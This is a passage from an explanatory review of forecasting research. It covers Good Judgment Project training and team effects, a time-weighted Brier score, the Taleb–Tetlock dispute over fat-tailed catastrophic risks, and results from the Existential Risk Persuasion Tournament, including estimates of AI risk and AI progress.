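The poster covers the first forecasts that 307 people made on each question in the first season. For untrained forecasters, b₀ was −1.18 and b₁ was 0.54. These estimates imply that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 33% of the time, compared with about 59% for trained forecasters, although the estimated effects of training were imprecise. The 2025 paper used 39,481 initial forecasts from 851 people over two seasons. Training significantly reduced compensatory bias in both seasons, but it reduced non-compensatory bias only in the second.

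This helps explain why the BIN analysis found that training mainly reduced noise. People who mistake noise for information make forecasts that are too extreme, which this model treats as compensatory bias. The two analyses may therefore describe much the same improvement. The low value of b₁ also shows that individuals' forecasts can be too extreme even when their average is too cautious.

### What teams improved

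GJP's teams had up to 25 members in the first season and 15 in the second. Members shared news and criticized each other's reasoning on a website. Teams outperformed solitary forecasters at every stage of a question, and in most periods teamwork improved accuracy more than training did. But even "untrained" teams were taught to give constructive criticism and maintain high standards of evidence, so the gain can't be attributed to conversation alone.

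People who worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts outperformed those who worked alone without seeing it, but did worse than teams. This suggests that teams benefited from sharing reasons as well as numbers. Within teams, people who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both seasons. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) analysed the teams' conversations and found that cooperative teams, and those that explicitly reasoned in probabilities, did better. These patterns do not prove that more talking or cooperation improves forecasts, since able and motivated people may do more of both.

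Teams could also be confidently wrong. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the question resolved yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

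GJP's teams were fairly free to organize their discussions. The IDEA protocol, which Hanea and colleagues described in the IJF in 2017, is more structured. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and it works as follows:

1. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a private estimate, including a lower bound, an upper bound and a best guess.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and any ambiguity in the question.
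3. Each expert gives a second private estimate and does not have to agree with the others.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by taking an average.

Making the first estimate privately stops early speakers from setting the group's opinion, and making the second privately removes the pressure to reach a consensus. GJP's results support the feedback and discussion in the second step, but its experiments did not test whether a private first estimate helps.

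### Do the gains survive a different scoring rule?

Much of this evidence depends on a Brier score that averages only the days on which a person had a forecast in place. This can reward people for waiting. Suppose a yes-or-no question stays open for ten days and resolves yes. Someone who forecasts 70% for five days and 90% for the next five averages 0.10. Someone who first forecasts on the last day, at 95%, gets a better score of 0.005.

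Schuler and colleagues propose a time-weighted Brier score to fix this:

TWBS = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w_T B_T) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T)

B is the Brier score on each of the question's T days, and w is a weight that grows over time. Schuler's team recommends weights of 1 on the first day, 2 on the second, and so on. On days before a person's first forecast, B is the score for giving every answer equal probability, which is 0.50 for a yes-or-no question. In the example, the early forecaster now scores 0.06 and the late one 0.41.

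The growing weights reflect the view that forecasting gets easier as information accumulates, so late mistakes are stronger evidence of poor foresight. Decision-makers might care more about early accuracy, since they often have to act long before a question closes. Schuler and colleagues reply that someone who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at first, and that future decisions should not be based on luck.

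Schuler and colleagues rescored 9,694 GJP forecasters on 498 questions. Training and teamwork had small benefits under the ordinary Brier score but no detectable benefits under the time-weighted one. Only membership of an elite team was still clearly associated with better time-weighted scores. The researchers suggest that training and coordinating with a team take time and so delay people's forecasts.

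This change is more likely due to the treatment of days without a forecast than to the growing weights. The weights cannot be the main reason because ordinary teams had their largest advantage over solitary forecasters in the last week, when the weights are highest, so weighting alone should have made teams look better. With equal weights and the same 0.50 penalty, the late forecaster in the example would score 0.45, and this version of the score gave almost the same results as the time-weighted one on GJP's data. However, GJP did not give its volunteers a score of 0.50 for each day they waited, and they might have started earlier if it had.

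There are also reasons to doubt that the new score measures ability better. It outperformed the ordinary Brier score in Schuler's simulations, but these mostly assumed that skilled forecasters start earlier. When the team removed the assumed links between skill and behaviour, the advantage disappeared. The team also supports the score by noting that it separates superforecasters from others more sharply. But superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members, so a score that rewards steady participation was bound to favour them. Finally, the researchers used a very strict significance threshold because they tested 29 variables, so they could have missed a small benefit from training or teamwork.

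Schuler's results therefore do not overturn the experiments, because they reflect both accuracy and promptness, while the experiments mainly measured how good people's forecasts were once they made them. Mellers and colleagues had also found that the gains from training and teams remained significant after adjusting for when people forecast and how often they updated. The original results are more relevant to an organization that assigns questions and requires an answer on the first day, while Schuler's are a useful warning for one that relies on volunteers to raise the alarm.

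*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis in *Psychological Science*, is a more direct challenge. It used a model that tries to separate ability from which questions people chose and when they made their forecasts. After controlling for these factors, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are part of a forecaster's skill. This is consistent with Merkle's findings on question choice. If training or teamwork improves those choices, controlling for them would hide a real benefit. But this reply is less convincing on timing, because Schuler's team counted timing as part of skill and still found no gain.

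Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with Hauenstein's team in which everyone would forecast the same questions within the same period. The Mack Institute lists it among its funded proposals. The experiment could show whether training and teamwork improve judgment when people cannot choose their questions or wait for more news. Because of the fixed period, it would not show whether training and teamwork make people slower to forecast.

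## Do tournament results extend to rare, distant or catastrophic events?

GJP's findings come from questions that stayed open for days or months, about events with a reasonable chance of happening. Governments also have to prepare for pandemics, large wars and other disasters that are rare or may be decades away. The IJF has published a heated exchange about whether tournaments can help with such events, and the results of a tournament on them.

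### Taleb's objection

The exchange grew out of a debate about COVID-19 forecasts between Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. In June 2020, Taleb posted a statement on the website of the International Institute of Forecasters as part of that debate. He, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo expanded it into *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which the IJF published in 2022. They mainly criticized forecasts that gave a single number for the death toll, but they also called superforecasting a "masquerade" and wrote in a footnote that using tournaments to assess extreme risks was "simply wrong".

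Their argument concerns fat-tailed variables, whose averages depend mostly on rare, very large values. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) examined major pandemics of the past 2,500 years and found that the death tolls were extremely fat-tailed. A tournament question might be whether the next pandemic will kill more than a million people. Even a perfect probability would be little help in estimating how much harm to expect, because it doesn't measure how far above a million the toll might go.

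The Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat tails, shows how much this can matter. If every loss is at least 1, the chance that a loss exceeds a threshold K is

P = K^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. An earlier IJF paper by Taleb (2019), *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the ratio needed to work out how much losses above K contribute to the expected loss:

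contribution = α/(α − 1) × K × P

| Threshold of 10 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing it | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| Average loss once crossed | 30 | 110 |
| Contribution to expected loss | 0.95 | 8.7 |

The chance of crossing the threshold rises about 2.5 times, while the contribution to expected loss rises about nine times. The two can also move in opposite directions. In a lognormal distribution with expected loss fixed at 100, raising the spread parameter σ from 1 to 3 lowers the chance of a loss above 100 from 31% to 7%, but raises the contribution of such losses to expected loss from 69 to 93.

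When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues estimate that α is below 1 for pandemics. A real death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it depends so heavily on the worst cases that past outbreaks are a poor guide to it. They calculate that even with an α of about 1.13, it would take 100 trillion observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would allow for a normal distribution.

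A good Brier score offers little reassurance, because missing a catastrophe costs a forecaster no more than missing a minor naval clash.

### The case for tournaments

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2023), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that GJP had never tried to assess extreme risks. IARPA wanted better short-run forecasts, so it picked questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. The three authors compared Taleb's complaint to dismissing an invention that improves eyesight by 30% because people still cannot see predators miles away. They did not dispute the mathematics, and they agreed that estimating the toll of a war between the United States and China would require forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and different scoring rules.

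They used signal detection theory, which distinguishes the ability to recognize a real threat from the willingness to raise an alarm, to argue that the two approaches are complementary. Suppose that each situation gives a forecaster an impression of danger. For both real threats and harmless situations, these impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but real threats look more dangerous by an average of d′. The forecaster raises an alarm whenever the impression exceeds a threshold.

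Tetlock's group roughly approximated d′, a measure of how well forecasters distinguish real threats from harmless situations, as 0.5 for ordinary forecasters and 1 for superforecasters. A forecaster who sets the alarm threshold at the average impression that real threats give will catch half of them. At that threshold, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms in 31% of harmless situations, and superforecasters in 16%. Better forecasting reduces false alarms for the same share of threats caught, and policymakers can still decide how vigilant to be.

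The example is less encouraging at the level of caution Taleb wants. To catch 99% of real threats, superforecasters would have to accept false alarms in 90% of harmless situations, compared with 96% for ordinary forecasters. False alarms are a bigger problem when threats are rare. If only one situation in 1,000 were a real threat, superforecasters who caught half of the threats would still raise more than 300 false alarms for each threat they caught.

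Tetlock's group argues more convincingly that precaution also relies on probabilities, even if nobody states them. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and they reserve precaution for systemic risks that multiply, as infections do. But someone still has to decide which claims of that kind are plausible enough to act on. People have described how genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider could cause global disaster, and it is hard to rank these scenarios against a new virus without judging how likely each one is.

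Tetlock and colleagues also conceded that they expect the benefits of GJP's methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knew how quickly. It could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such events. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.01% has an expected score only 0.0002 worse than one who says 1%, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. Tetlock's group suggested logarithmic scoring, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(p) when an event they assigned probability p happens. If the event in this example happened, the penalties would be 9.2 for the 0.01% forecast and 4.6 for the 1% forecast, whereas the Brier scores would be 2.00 and 1.96.

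### Taleb's rejoinder

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) declined to answer most of these points, saying that earlier papers had covered them. They did reject the claim that the approaches are complementary. Tetlock's group had cited a 2013 paper by Taleb and Tetlock in support of that claim, but Taleb said the paper's point was the opposite.

The rejoinder added a mathematical result about how errors in a probability affect the corresponding threshold. In the Pareto example, the threshold for probability P is K = P^(−1/α), so halving P multiplies K by 2^(1/α), which is about 1.6 when α is 1.5 and 4 when α is 0.5. If P is uncertain and might be close enough to zero, the average K can be infinite. A small error in the probability of a "major war" can therefore correspond to a huge error in how large a war the forecaster has in mind.

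This is a good reason not to rely on one probability at one threshold. Forecasts at several thresholds can still be useful because they can reveal the shape of the tail. In the Pareto example, the chance of a loss above 100 is 0.1% when α is 1.5 and 0.6% when α is 1.1, so anyone who could reliably tell those probabilities apart could distinguish the two tails. GJP's questions provide no evidence that people can make that distinction.

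Taleb and colleagues did not explain how to identify frivolous risk claims without judging probabilities. They said only that the language of false positives suits medicine better than insurance. They did not answer the question, in a footnote, of why Taleb had once praised Tetlock's 2005 study of experts, which also used Brier scores.

Tetlock's group had challenged Taleb to publish the performance of his strategies for hedging against market crashes. The rejoinder called this unscientific because a single track record proves little, and said that qualified investors could already see the returns. It then asked why such good forecasters needed grants and donations instead of getting rich. The objection about track records applies to that question in much the same way.

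Taleb's side also asked, reasonably, whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. Tetlock's group had already offered a stronger example, in which a US president learns in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 has risen from 1% to 10%. The rejoinder did not address that example. Both examples were hypothetical, and neither side named a real decision that better probabilities had improved.

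### A tournament on human survival

Tetlock had meanwhile begun working on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) admitted that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly. They proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, which organizers can check immediately.

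The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put this into practice from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the results in the IJF in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the forecasts, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organizers later merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group for more debate, and then everyone forecast individually again. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

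The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians below. Readers' comments on it cite the nuclear war figures, and the AI figures come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate of risk by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
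| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

According to the institute, the gap between the groups in percentage points was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war, but the specialists' estimates of extinction risk were seven to eight times as high as the other group's for both threats. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the estimates reflected general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

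The specialists were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long prioritized existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A question's wording can also strongly affect estimates of small probabilities. In the researchers' survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experienced forecasters are probably less susceptible, but it is unclear by how much.

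### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of debate barely moved either group. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were seeking support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. As evidence for the second explanation, they note that participants who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were. However, one would expect the same pattern of forecasts from people who sincerely think that AI will become dangerous only later.

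The tournament may also have given participants little chance to persuade each other. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled that written exchanges were slow, feedback took more than a week, and motivation had fallen by the time the two groups met. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) followed up on the disagreement over AI with two studies in which AI specialists and skilled forecasters with opposing views shared their best arguments and had incentives to understand each other's position. An earlier report from the project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, covered 22 participants. Again, neither group changed its long-term estimates, but the participants named questions,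 due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their minds.

The groups' estimates were also closer for longer time horizons. For 2500 and beyond, both put the risk of extremely bad outcomes from AI at 30% to 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about when such an outcome might happen. Their agreement on the long-term risk does not make the estimate more credible, since nobody has a track record of forecasting centuries ahead.

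This kind of stubbornness is common among researchers who work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike the tournament's participants, those scholars usually had new data to argue about.

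### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

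| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have missed all four of these, so they should not count as separate failures. On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the specialists, though both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of green hydrogen was $4.50 per kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, while the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters also forecast that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the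 air a year and the specialists forecast 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

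The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. So far it has not, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while accepting that they may be wrong. They may well be the best available, but the early scores give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' figures or the specialists'. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

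### Forecasts that have had 25 years to resolve

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within five, ten and 25 years. The predictions concerned nuclear proliferation and national borders, which change slowly and should be easier to forecast than most of world politics. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy declined faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range. Expertise can therefore help with distant events, but only in some subjects.

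Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even a 25-year track record can depend on whether a single rare event happens, which makes it hard to identify people who are good at forecasting catastrophes.
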